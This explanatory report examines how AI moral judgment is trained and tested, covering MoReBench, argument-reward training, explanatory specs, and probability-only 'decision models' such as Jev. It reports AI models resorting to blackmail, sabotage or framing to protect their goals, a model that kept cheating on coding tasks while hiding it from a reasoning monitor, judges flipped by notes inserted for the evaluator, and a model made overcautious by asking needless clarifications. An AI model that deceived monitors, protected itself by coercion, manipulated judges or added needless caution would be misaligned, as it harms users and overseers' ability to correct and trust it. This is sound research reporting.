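A model trained only on verdicts has to infer the reasons, so the hospital could supply those too. The consultant could write her reason next to each verdict, for example that the patient understood the operation and refused it. In the example of the 100 treatments, the model would then no longer depend on five unusual cases to learn whether consent or benefit mattered to her. Developers have included reasons by grading a model's reasoning against criteria that experts wrote, rewarding it for good arguments, and training it on documents that explain the principles behind the verdicts.

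### Criteria written by moral philosophers

*MoReBench*, the test of moral reasoning to which 53 experts contributed, grades a model's reasoning, whichever side it takes. It contains 1,000 dilemmas. In about three-fifths of them, someone asks for advice, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal a friend has cooked. In the rest, an AI must decide how to act, for example whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

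An expert wrote at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. Each criterion covers a single point and has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert then reviewed the list and could change it. For the woman with gangrene, part of such a list might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that her understanding varies from day to day | +3 |
| Suggests asking her again on a day when she understands | +2 |
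| Explains why her daughter's wish counts for less than her own | +2 |
| Recommends operating without assessing her capacity | −3 |

A response gets the top score if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one. A language model checks this because there are 23,018 criteria in all.

The team tested whether the criteria favor one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote careful arguments of about 500 words for an assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The two sets of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because a model can earn full credit on either side, the criteria suit a field in which experts have lasting disagreements, but a high score is no evidence that the verdict is right.

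The team then graded 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the thinking they wrote before answering. For most of the commercial models, only a summary of that thinking was available.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Reasoning clearly and systematically | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
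| Helping the person see the options and their consequences | 50.1% |
| Explaining how the considerations bear on one another | 47.9% |

The models did worst at the last of these, the part of moral reasoning that a list of cues also leaves out. Their scores ranged from 26.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65.1% for a Qwen3 model. When asked to reason within a particular ethical theory, the models did best with Kantian and utilitarian ethics (about 65% each) and worst with a theory that derives morality from bargaining between self-interested people (57%).

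Measures of user preference, general knowledge, mathematics and coding did not predict these results. The correlations were all between −.25 and .22, although 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate link. The largest model in a family was rarely the best. The team suspects that smaller models meet more of the criteria because they write out steps that larger ones can take without writing them down. If so, the score partly measures how much of its reasoning a model writes out.

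Developers can also use such criteria as a reward during training. A hospital could ask its consultants for a list like the one above and reward the model for every point it covers. The danger is that the model learns to mention the patient's fluctuating capacity without letting it affect the verdict.

### Rewarding a model for good arguments

Writing criteria for every case is slow, so a developer might hope to reward good argument in general instead. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this at Google DeepMind in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). They started from the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better. Their method had four steps.

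1. *Find real dilemmas.* A larger model extracted 185 conflicts between duties from four novels, among them *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and translated each into logical statements. A program that checks logic kept the 156 in which a person could fulfill either duty but not both.
2. *Write arguments.* A small model, Gemma-4 4B, argued each dilemma from the standpoint of five ethical theories in turn, writing eight answers each time.
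3. *Judge them.* The same model compared all 28 pairs of answers for quality of argument, once in each order. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
4. *Reward the winners.* The results gave each answer a strength $s$, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the strong ones.

The strengths come from a formula that resembles the one for reward models but leaves room for ties:

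$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \nu\, e^{s_j}}, \qquad \nu > 1$$

If $\nu$ is 1.5, for example, two equally strong answers each win 40% of the time and tie the other 20%. The team subtracted a length penalty from each answer's strength. They applied the reward only to the visible answer, not to the thinking before it, a technique they call masking.

The small model judged arguments reasonably well. The team tested it on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had already rated. In about two-thirds of the pairs, it chose the same argument regardless of which came first, and its choice matched the human raters' in 78.5% of those. Where people strongly preferred one argument, its choice matched theirs 93% of the time.

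Before and after training, the team tested the model on ambiguous dilemmas, posts from people asking for advice, and fables for which it had to choose the correct moral.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever side is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
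| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more consistent and more direct, but it flattered people about as often as before, accepted their framing more readily and understood fables slightly less well. The measured rate of accepting the framing depends heavily on which model scores the replies. Before training, it was 5% when the model scored its own replies and 54% when a larger model scored them. Both sets of scores showed an increase after training.

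The model also came to write in shorter sentences, using "must" and "should" more often and "because" and "although" less often. Of the stylistic features the team tracked, words like "must" were most strongly linked to reward. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts learns to start from the nearest available premise, which is usually the one in the user's question. If they are right, a daughter who writes that her mother is "too confused to know what she wants" would get a firm answer that takes the confusion for granted, and the answer would be the same whichever option she listed first.

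Adding four well-chosen examples to the untrained model's instructions also made it more consistent. Its verdict changed with the order of the options only 2.1% of the time. It also sided with the narrator much less often (26.8%), but it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

These results are compatible with Goldberg's. His formulas gained accuracy through consistency while keeping roughly the judge's own weights, whereas training on arguments reduced the effect of order but also changed how the model used the information it was given. In the lens model's terms, $R_s$ can rise while $G$ falls, and the fall in $G$ can be large enough to lower accuracy overall.

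This experiment used no ethicists' verdicts or reasons, so it does not show that training on experts would fail. A panel of ethicists might have marked down arguments that accepted a doubtful premise, which the small model apparently did too rarely. They might also have been impressed by confident prose, and nobody has yet run the experiment with ethicists as judges. The team trained the small model only once in each of three versions, but all three showed the same split between consistency and the other measures. In the other two versions, which used computer-generated dilemmas or rewarded the thinking as well, the model sided with narrators about 4 points more often. These results are enough to rule out using consistency under reordering as a stand-in for good moral judgment.

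### Moral rewards under pressure from a persona

A reward for moral reasoning might still be useful if it made a model harder to talk out of its principles. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The training rewarded some models for moral actions in the game and others for moral reasoning, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored from 0 to 4. A control group received random rewards. All the models sometimes received instructions during training to adopt a persona that rejects ethics.

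Singh then tested the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, on 205 stories with four possible actions each. The scores combine ratings for harm, deception, selfishness and similar faults, so less ethical choices score higher.

| Reward in training | Score without a persona | Average rise across five personas | Score when playing a named fictional schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | .060 | .175 | .280 |
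| Random | .062 | .168 | .282 |
| Moral actions | .041 | .045 | .197 |
| Moral reasoning | .045 | .030 | .167 |

Training with the personas did not help by itself, since models trained with random rewards did no better than the original model. Both moral rewards helped a great deal, except against role-play as a well-known character, where they were only partly effective.

It is less clear that rewarding reasons works better than rewarding actions. The model already cooperated in over 95% of rounds, so the action reward had almost nothing to reinforce and applied in fewer than 1% of attempts. In a smaller comparison without personas in training, the two rewards did equally well. Both also reduced accuracy on 200 standard questions about right and wrong from 78% to about 67%, a much larger loss than the one on fables.

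Singh did not check the scores for reasoning against human moral judgments. With an earlier model of 2 billion parameters, the judge gave nearly every response the same score, and the model learned to talk about ethics without acting on it. Singh calls this an "articulacy-commitment gap" and thinks it narrows in larger models, but the evidence comes from only a few of them.

### Documents that explain the principles

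AI developers have begun to write their principles down at length and train models on the text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and it plays a central part in their training. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wants models to show good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that current models do not yet fully follow the new version and that OpenAI is looking for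 training methods that would help them absorb it.

The clearest evidence that explanations affect how a model extends verdicts to new cases comes from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained such preferences by a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. Afterwards, the first copy favored cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

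Anthropic has tested the same idea on behavior that matters more. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses fictional scenarios in which an AI can protect itself or its goals by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

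This is close to a direct comparison of verdicts with and without reasons, since the AI made the acceptable choice in both sets of examples. However, to obtain the reasoned examples, the team gave Claude extra instructions, such as to be open about its reasoning and leave important decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The two sets may therefore differ in tone and caution as well as in reasons.

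In a third set of examples, which were closer to an ethics consultant's work, a user faced a dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on them worked as well as training on the scenarios and took only a 28th as much text. Claude had improved the advice by rewriting each response to follow the constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of bad behavior was 19%, about 19 times as high as with it.

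Training on bare verdicts can also make a test misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, which one earlier model failed up to 96% of the time. A perfect score is weaker evidence of good behavior in other situations when a model was trained on scenarios like those in the test.

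Li and colleagues tested whether reasons matter in themselves or merely add detail. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one broke them into many subrules and was as long as the version with explanations. Both longer versions led to better behavior than the bare rules. Explanations worked better than subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its rules to justify doing harm. In one model, this occurred 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. Only part of the benefit of explaining a principle therefore comes from saying more about what it requires.

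Other groups have had similar results, but with more trouble. *Document tuning instills durable animal compassion in LLMs* reports that a model trained on documents scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while one trained on equivalent instructions scored 40%. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts to train Gemini 3 Flash this way. The early models could list the values in the documents but did not reliably act on them. Training on examples of good behavior improved results on every safety test, while training on documents improved results on most of them. But when many of the examples showed the AI sensibly asking for clarification, the model began to ask for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

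For a hospital, the main gap in this research is that it covers cases where the right behavior was already clear. Nobody doubts, for example, that an AI should refrain from blackmail. The reasons also came from the companies and from Claude, not from ethicists who had decided real cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way, and so don't help with difficult cases. Consultants who explained only their easiest verdicts would leave the same gap. An explanation of a case in which saving a patient's life conflicts with respecting her refusal would help most with the amputation, but consultants are likely to disagree about what that explanation should be.

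### Whether the written reasons are the operative ones

A model trained in any of these ways can produce a good explanation. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, which found that people may rate a model's moral justifications and advice as highly as a professional ethicist's, or higher. Such ratings measure how good an explanation looks, and the raters may not even know who wrote it. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without being told the source. A rater can't tell from the text whether the considerations it mentions produced the verdict. The philosophers who wrote for *MoReBench* could argue equally well for a conclusion assigned to them, and so can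 a language model.

There are signs that models' explanations sometimes don't reflect what led to their verdicts. Yu and colleagues mention research in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. A simpler test is to swap the order of the options. Explanations don't normally mention which option came first, so if the swap changes the verdict, the explanation is missing something that affected it. By this test, the small Gemma model's explanations were incomplete in at least 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and at least 6.6% after it.

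The hospital could run a similar check by editing its files. Suppose the model advises against amputation and gives the reason that the patient understands the operation and refuses it. If the hospital changes the file so that she agrees, the advice should change. If the hospital only rewords the notes to describe her refusal in terms of the death it will cause, the advice should stay the same. A model that fails either check has given a reason that is false or incomplete.

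Evaluators can read a model's thinking as well as its answer, but the two may not match. Across the 14 models in *MoReBench*, the quality of the thinking correlated only weakly with the quality of the final response (.21, or .47 after adjusting for length), and either figure could be due to chance. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their training moved text from the thinking to the answer. The thinking shrank from 392 words to 265, while the answer grew from 780 to 1,078 and repeated less of the thinking. An explanation can share fewer words with the thinking and still be true, but the researchers warn that rewarding only the answer may separate the justification a model gives from the verdict it reaches.

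Rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning can be worse. Singh cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a model worked on coding tasks while a second model checked its reasoning for signs of cheating. When training heavily penalized those signs, the first model kept cheating but stopped writing about it openly. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure directly on written reasoning.

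Training on consultants' reasons carries the same risk, and consultants also do not always know why they reached a verdict. Many people in the runaway boxcar experiment could not explain some of their own verdicts. Suppose that consultants sometimes give way to families who threaten to sue, but write that the operation was in the patient's best interests. A model trained on their verdicts and reasons would learn to give way in the same cases and offer the same reason. The hospital would be no closer to discovering that the threats had influenced the verdicts.

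The hospital could instead treat the written reasons as the standard and correct any verdicts that do not fit them, much as Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution. That would remove the influence of the threats if the written reasons were a better guide than the verdicts, but sometimes they would not be. A consultant may correctly sense that a patient is frightened of her daughter without being able to explain how she knows. If every verdict had to follow from its written reason, the hospital would overrule the consultant.

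Li and colleagues' method is a way to teach a model reasons without rewarding it for reciting them. They trained a model first on explanatory documents and then on examples of good behavior with no written reasoning. It behaved better than a model trained on examples that included reasoning, though with enough examples the second approach caught up in one of the two models they used. A hospital could likewise train a model on documents about a patient's right to refuse treatment and not score its written reasoning. The reasoning would then be better evidence of what the model relies on, though the hospital would still have to check it by changing the facts in the file.

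## Testing moral verdicts that come with a probability and no explanation

Some models give verdicts without reasons that anyone could check. Suppose the surgeons send the file of the woman with gangrene to a model that returns only "wrong to operate, 80%". The hospital can test the model by comparing its probabilities with experts' verdicts, or by altering details in the file to see how the answer changes. For either test, it first has to settle what the 80% is a probability of.

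### What "80% wrong" can mean

The figure could be any of these:

- the chance that an ethics consultant chosen at random would object to the operation
- the chance that most consultants would object
- the chance that the operation is wrong

The hospital can score a claim about what consultants would say by asking them, but it has no way to score a probability that the operation is morally wrong, because no later event settles whether it was.

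The chances that a test can score may differ a good deal. If 60% of all consultants would object, the chance that a random consultant objects is 60%, the chance that a majority of a random panel of 11 objects is about 75%, and the chance that most of the profession objects is 100%. Which of these a model estimates depends on its labels. A model fitted to one consultant's verdict per file estimates the chance that a single consultant objects, while a model fitted to panels' majority votes estimates the chance that most of a panel objects.

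Even a predicted 50% chance that a randomly chosen consultant would object is ambiguous. The profession may be evenly split over the case, or nearly everyone may agree and the model cannot predict which side they take. Asking more colleagues would settle the case only if nearly everyone agrees.

A model can match the majority's moral judgment and still misjudge how divided people are. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Takemoto of dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Larger language models agreed closely with people's overall preferences, but the models' preferences were almost absolute where people's were more mixed.

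### A calibrated model can be useless

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A model is calibrated if consultants object to about 80% of the proposals it rates at 80%, about 10% of those it rates at 10%, and so on.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 files, each with one proposed treatment and the verdict of one randomly chosen consultant. The consultants objected to 240 of the treatments. A model that gives every file a 24% chance of objection is perfectly calibrated, but it does not distinguish between files. A second model gives 200 files an 80% chance, and consultants objected to 160 of them. It gives the other 800 a 10% chance, and consultants objected to 80. This model is also perfectly calibrated, and far more useful.

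The Brier score, used earlier for the parole forecasts, separates the two. It is a *proper* score, meaning that forecasters get their best expected result by stating the probability they believe. Because both models' forecasts match the objection rates, a group of files with objection rate $q$ scores $q(1-q)$.

$$\text{always 24\%: } 0.24 \times 0.76 = 0.182$$

$$\text{two ratings: } 0.2\,(0.8 \times 0.2) + 0.8\,(0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.104$$

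Lower is better, though noise in the consultants' verdicts keeps even the best possible model above zero.

Neither measure shows where the errors are. Suppose 50 of the 800 files rated at 10% concern competent patients who refuse life-saving treatment:

| Files | Number | Stated chance of objection | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated likely to draw an objection | 200 | 80% | 160 (80%) |
| Rated unlikely: competent refusals | 50 | 10% | 45 (90%) |
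| Rated unlikely: all others | 750 | 10% | 35 (5%) |

The model is badly wrong about competent refusals, but its overall calibration is perfect. Its Brier score is still 0.104, because the score depends only on how many objections each rating received. The hospital would find the problem only by checking competent refusals separately.

Checking calibration requires many cases. If a perfectly calibrated model gave each of 20 files an 80% chance of drawing an objection, anything from 12 to 19 objections would be unsurprising. The 69 cases behind METHAD would be too few to do this for even one kind of dilemma.

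A real model can also be calibrated and nearly useless. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested CLM, an openly available model that picks the better of two answers to a question. The usual measure of miscalibration is *expected calibration error*, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. CLM's error was as high as 0.40 at first. Applying the same adjustment to all its confidence figures reduced the error to 0.06 or less on every test. Swapping the order of the answers changed only 0.02% of CLM's choices, compared with 22% for a language model of the same size. But on the two hardest tests of paired answers, CLM was right 51% and 48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

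### The decision models of late 2026

Since September 2026, developers have released many models that return a probability and no explanation. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes how they work. The user describes a situation and asks one or more questions, each with a list of allowed answers. The model returns a probability for every answer and writes no text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe released on September 15. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. The company says it trained Jev to give calibrated probabilities, but it has not published the design, the training data or the reward.

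Tang and Zheng found 28 papers on such models within ten days of Jev's release. They trace most of the idea to older methods, and they found no evidence that the format itself improves accuracy over reading a comparable language model's probabilities for the same answers. A community index listed more than 170 decision models by October, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). These models are very cheap to use. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev about 346,000 requests for less than $10.

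Two studies compare decision models with language models that write out a verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave eight decision models and seven language models pairs of answers, one known to be better. They made a change that should not affect the verdict, such as swapping the answers or adding that 90% of people prefer the worse one. Models sometimes change their verdict even when they get the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted the rate of those changes from the rate after the alteration. They called a model biased on a test if it clearly reacted wrongly to more than 5 prompts in 100 beyond chance. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested 14 decision models against four language-model judges on 11 existing benchmarks.

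| Measure | Decision models | Language models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict on an identical prompt (Lukassen and colleagues) | 90.5–100% | 90.7–98.2% |
| Extra verdicts that change when the answers swap places (Lukassen and colleagues) | up to 24 in 100 | up to 6 in 100 |
| Expected calibration error (Subramanian) | 0.019–0.132 | 0.038–0.087 |
| Correct verdicts that a note to the evaluator reverses (Subramanian) | 0–49% | 0.4–2.3% |

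Six of the eight decision models in the first study repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts, but all eight were biased on at least three of the 12 tests. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Part of that drop may not be bias, since the rewriting could also have made the answers less clear. Five of the eight were also biased toward the answer that most people supposedly preferred, a bias that none of the 2026 language models showed.

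Good calibration did not prevent manipulation in Subramanian's tests. Jev had the lowest calibration error of any judge, at 0.019, but inserting a note to the evaluator into the worse answer reversed 23% of its correct verdicts. The same technique reversed almost none of the correct verdicts of some other decision models and 77% of those of one small language model, so resistance depends more on the particular model than on the format.

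A model's stated confidence partly indicates how stable its verdict is. In most of the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, irrelevant changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that decision models gave with less than 60% confidence, and only 3% of those they gave with more than 90%. But emotional tone and invented citations attached to the better answer reversed even confident verdicts.

These tests mostly cover subjects other than ethics. The paired answers solve mathematics and science problems or reply to ordinary chat requests. The 37 datasets that Deußer and colleagues used range from film reviews to science exams, and the closest they come to ethics is detecting toxic comments and unfair contract terms. As Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) point out in *JEV versus LLMs*, calibration depends on the cases as well as the model, so good results on one set of texts may not carry over to another. In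 the existing tests, Jev's yes-or-no probabilities often needed a cutoff other than 50%. On unfair terms of service, choosing better cutoffs raised a combined score for missed cases and false alarms from 0.50 to 0.75. A hospital would therefore have to check calibration on its own files against its own consultants' verdicts. Even then, it would learn only how well the model predicts the consultants, including any bias they share.

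### Tests that need no answer key

Some errors show up without anyone knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed looking for them in models whose answers people cannot verify. Their method needs a rule of the following form, where $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are cases and $f$ is the model:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

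If the cases are related by $P$, the correct answers must be related by $Q$, whatever those answers are. If the model's answers are not related by $Q$, at least one of them is wrong, though the test cannot show which.

Chess has many such rules. For example, swapping the two players' pieces and mirroring the board leaves the position equally good for the player whose turn it is. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, and found rare positions in which rotating or mirroring the board changed its estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points.

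They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail but granted it when the record was worse. We can see that something is wrong with these answers without knowing who deserves bail. Newer models would probably do better on this test, but the method still applies, and the hospital could use it in four ways.

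**Repeat the case.** If the answer changes when nothing in the file has, the model is noisy. Most decision models pass this test easily.

One test is to change an irrelevant detail and see whether the verdict changes. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) asked Jev to sentence a shoplifter to between three and nine months, after mentioning that someone had rolled two dice. The average sentence was 6.3 months when the dice added up to 2 and 6.8 months when they added up to 12. In an earlier experiment, a roll of 9 instead of 3 added 2.5 months to the sentences given by legal professionals. The same difference added only 0.3 months to Jev's.

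The verdict alone can hide such effects. Imperatrice and colleagues also gave Jev a classic choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, similar to the one on which philosophers changed their answers. Jev chose the sure outcome at least 97% of the time, whether the wording described gains or losses. But changing the wording from gains to losses raised the probability it gave the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. In a reworded version of the question, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. A hospital that ranked its files by Jev's probabilities could therefore rank them partly by how the notes were worded.

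**Changing a relevant detail.** The bail test does this, and so does the earlier check in which the file is edited so that the woman agrees to the operation. Such a test can usually show only whether the probability moves in the right direction, because nobody can say exactly how far it should move.

Testers can ask the model related questions and check whether its probabilities are consistent. The probabilities for "operating is permissible" and "operating is not permissible" should add up to 1. An act that is morally required is also permissible, so "required" should never get a higher probability than "permissible".

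*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev on 160 texts, each with exactly one of three possible labels. The researchers asked separately whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but Jev's total was off by 0.064 on average, about five times as much as random variation between identical requests would explain. Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, was off by 0.122 when it wrote its probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the researchers took them from the probabilities it gave to possible first words of its answer. With the first-word method, Qwen rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs.

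A calibrated model can fail this test because calibration is measured on one question at a time and averaged over many cases. Suppose consultants object to the treatment in half of all files. A model could always answer 50% when asked whether a treatment is wrong, and give well-informed answers of 90% or 10% when asked whether it is permissible. It would be calibrated on both questions but would rate some treatments 90% likely to be permissible and 50% likely to be wrong.

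Familiar questions can make a model look more coherent than it is. Two things cannot be more likely together than either is alone. Jev got a famous puzzle that tests this rule right in all 500 attempts, but got a variant by Imperatrice and colleagues wrong in all 500, with about 95% confidence. Across 30 more such puzzles, it broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses.

### Whether the rules hold for moral verdicts

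The rules of chess guarantee that a mirrored position is equally good, but calling a detail of a moral case irrelevant is often itself a moral judgment. One consultant may regard the daughter's wishes as a distraction, while another gives them weight. If holists about reasons are right, a detail can also be irrelevant in one case and important in another. The hospital can therefore count a changed verdict as an error only if it is confident that the changed detail doesn't matter, as it can be with the dice but not always with the daughter's wishes.

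Coherence looks safer because it relies only on logic. Yet the majority view of a group can be incoherent even when every member is coherent. Suppose three consultants judge the amputation case like this:

| | She understands her decision | Surgeons must respect the refusal of anyone who understands | Operating is permissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant A | Yes | Yes | No |
| Consultant B | Yes | No | Yes |
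| Consultant C | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Although each consultant's answers are consistent with one another, the majority answers are not, so a model that predicted every majority correctly would fail a coherence test. This failure would show that the model's answers cannot all be true, but not that the model had misjudged what most consultants think.

### Verdicts under pressure

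Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether an endorsement without an argument changes a model's verdict. They gave nine language models 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions, each with two possible answers, then added that experts or most people favored one answer. Sometimes this was the benchmark's correct answer, and sometimes it was the other one. The table shows the results for the most strongly worded endorsements.

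| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Average ratio across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 40% | 32% | 1.58 |
| Moral questions | 37% | 37% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that on moral questions the models follow good and bad advice at similar rates. Asking the models to reason first raised both rates to about 51%, and telling them to judge independently lowered both to about 17%.

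The ratio of 1.04 has a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models gave the benchmark's answer to only 50.3% of the moral questions, about what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the answer key, it can't distinguish an endorsement that agrees with the key from one that disagrees. The researchers found that moral answers were still easier to overturn than factual ones when they kept only confident answers, or only questions on which most of the models agreed, but neither check shows that the models could recognize the benchmark's answers. A single sentence of endorsement overturned more than a third of the moral verdicts, and this finding is more secure because it doesn't depend on the answer key. The rate ranged from about 11% for one model to about 65% for two others, and all nine models are now old.

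A model can be right to change its verdict in response to an endorsement. If its job is to predict what most consultants would say, a true report that 90% of them object is excellent evidence. The same report is much weaker evidence that the operation is wrong, and a false report should not count at all. A hospital therefore needs to know what the model's probability refers to before deciding whether such a change is a fault.

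Arguments are harder still to classify, because a good judge should sometimes change their mind on hearing one. Suttle and Lillis (2026) studied this in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four language models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty set-ups of these or other models then read the facts and one argument from each side and decided who should win.

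The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if only the merits of the case mattered. Instead, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Some of this may be legitimate, since a better advocate may raise a point the judge would have missed. An advocate given the arguments from the real case did slightly better against a copy of itself without them, so the content of the arguments had some effect. Reversing the order of the two sides changed the result in 11–58% of trials, which is harder to defend.

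A small OpenAI model set to do very little reasoning was the judge whose rulings changed most with the order of the arguments, and also the one that skilled advocates swayed least. Yet when it was given only one side's argument, its ruling changed 82% of the time. It apparently resisted the better advocate because it could not distinguish the better argument from the worse one. In the amputation case, a model like this might seem admirably unaffected by the daughter's well-written letter, yet decide according to whether her letter or her mother's statement came first.

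### Why no test can confirm a verdict

A failed test can rule out a claim about the model, but passing leaves other errors possible.

| Test | What a failure shows | How a model can pass and still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the case | Its verdicts are noisy | It makes the same mistake every time |
| Change an irrelevant detail | That detail affects its answer | It relies on another detail that nobody tried |
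| Change a relevant detail | It ignores the detail or uses it backwards | It gives the detail too little weight |
| Ask related questions | At least one answer is wrong | Its mistakes fit together |
| Add pressure or advocacy | Endorsements, skill or order sway it | It is stubborn, or cannot tell arguments apart |
| Compare its probabilities with experts' verdicts | It misjudges how often experts object | The experts are wrong too |

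Testing more cases would not close these gaps, because tests without an answer key only compare a model's answers with one another. If every rating of how permissible an operation is were 10 points too high, as in the earlier example of shared bias, the errors would cancel in any comparison between two ratings.

A model that weighs only medical benefit and harm, like the one in the example of the 100 treatments, could also pass most of the tests. Its verdicts would be repeatable and logically coherent, would not depend on names or dice, and would change in the right direction when the prognosis improved. It would fail if the hospital changed the patient's refusal into consent, but the hospital would run that test only if it already believed that consent matters. The hospital can therefore use the tests to enforce moral principles it already holds, but not to discover one it has overlooked.

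A model that passes one test may still fail another. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to give consistent answers to a question and its opposite, it improved on that test but became slightly less consistent when they reworded questions. They also found up to nine times as many serious failures in the chess engine Leela by searching for them deliberately as by sampling positions at random. Training another model to score well with the judge also searches for the judge's failures, even if no one intends it to.

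### Training a model to please the judge

Suppose the hospital uses its calibrated model as a judge and trains an assistant to recommend treatments that the judge rates unlikely to draw an objection. The judge rates a forced operation on a competent patient at 10%, the same as hundreds of harmless proposals, so training does nothing to discourage such operations. If the assistant recommended them more often, they might make up 400 of the 800 proposals rated at 10%, instead of 50. Consultants would then object to about 47% of these proposals, even though the same model had passed the calibration test, because the mix of cases would have changed.

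In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training with harmful answers in place of forced operations. Before training, they compared Jev's verdicts with human labels. Jev rated 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe with at least 93% confidence, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. They then trained two small language models, in 11 runs, to give answers that Jev rated as unlikely to be harmful. They measured the remaining harm with a safety model that played no part in the reward.

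The training made the models safer overall. In one version, which also rewarded helpfulness, attempts to get harmful answers out of Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 29% of the time before training and at most 3% afterwards. The harmful answers that Jev confidently passed became rarer in all 11 runs, and in seven the drop was too large to be chance. But in most runs they declined more slowly than the harmful answers Jev could recognize, so they made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained.

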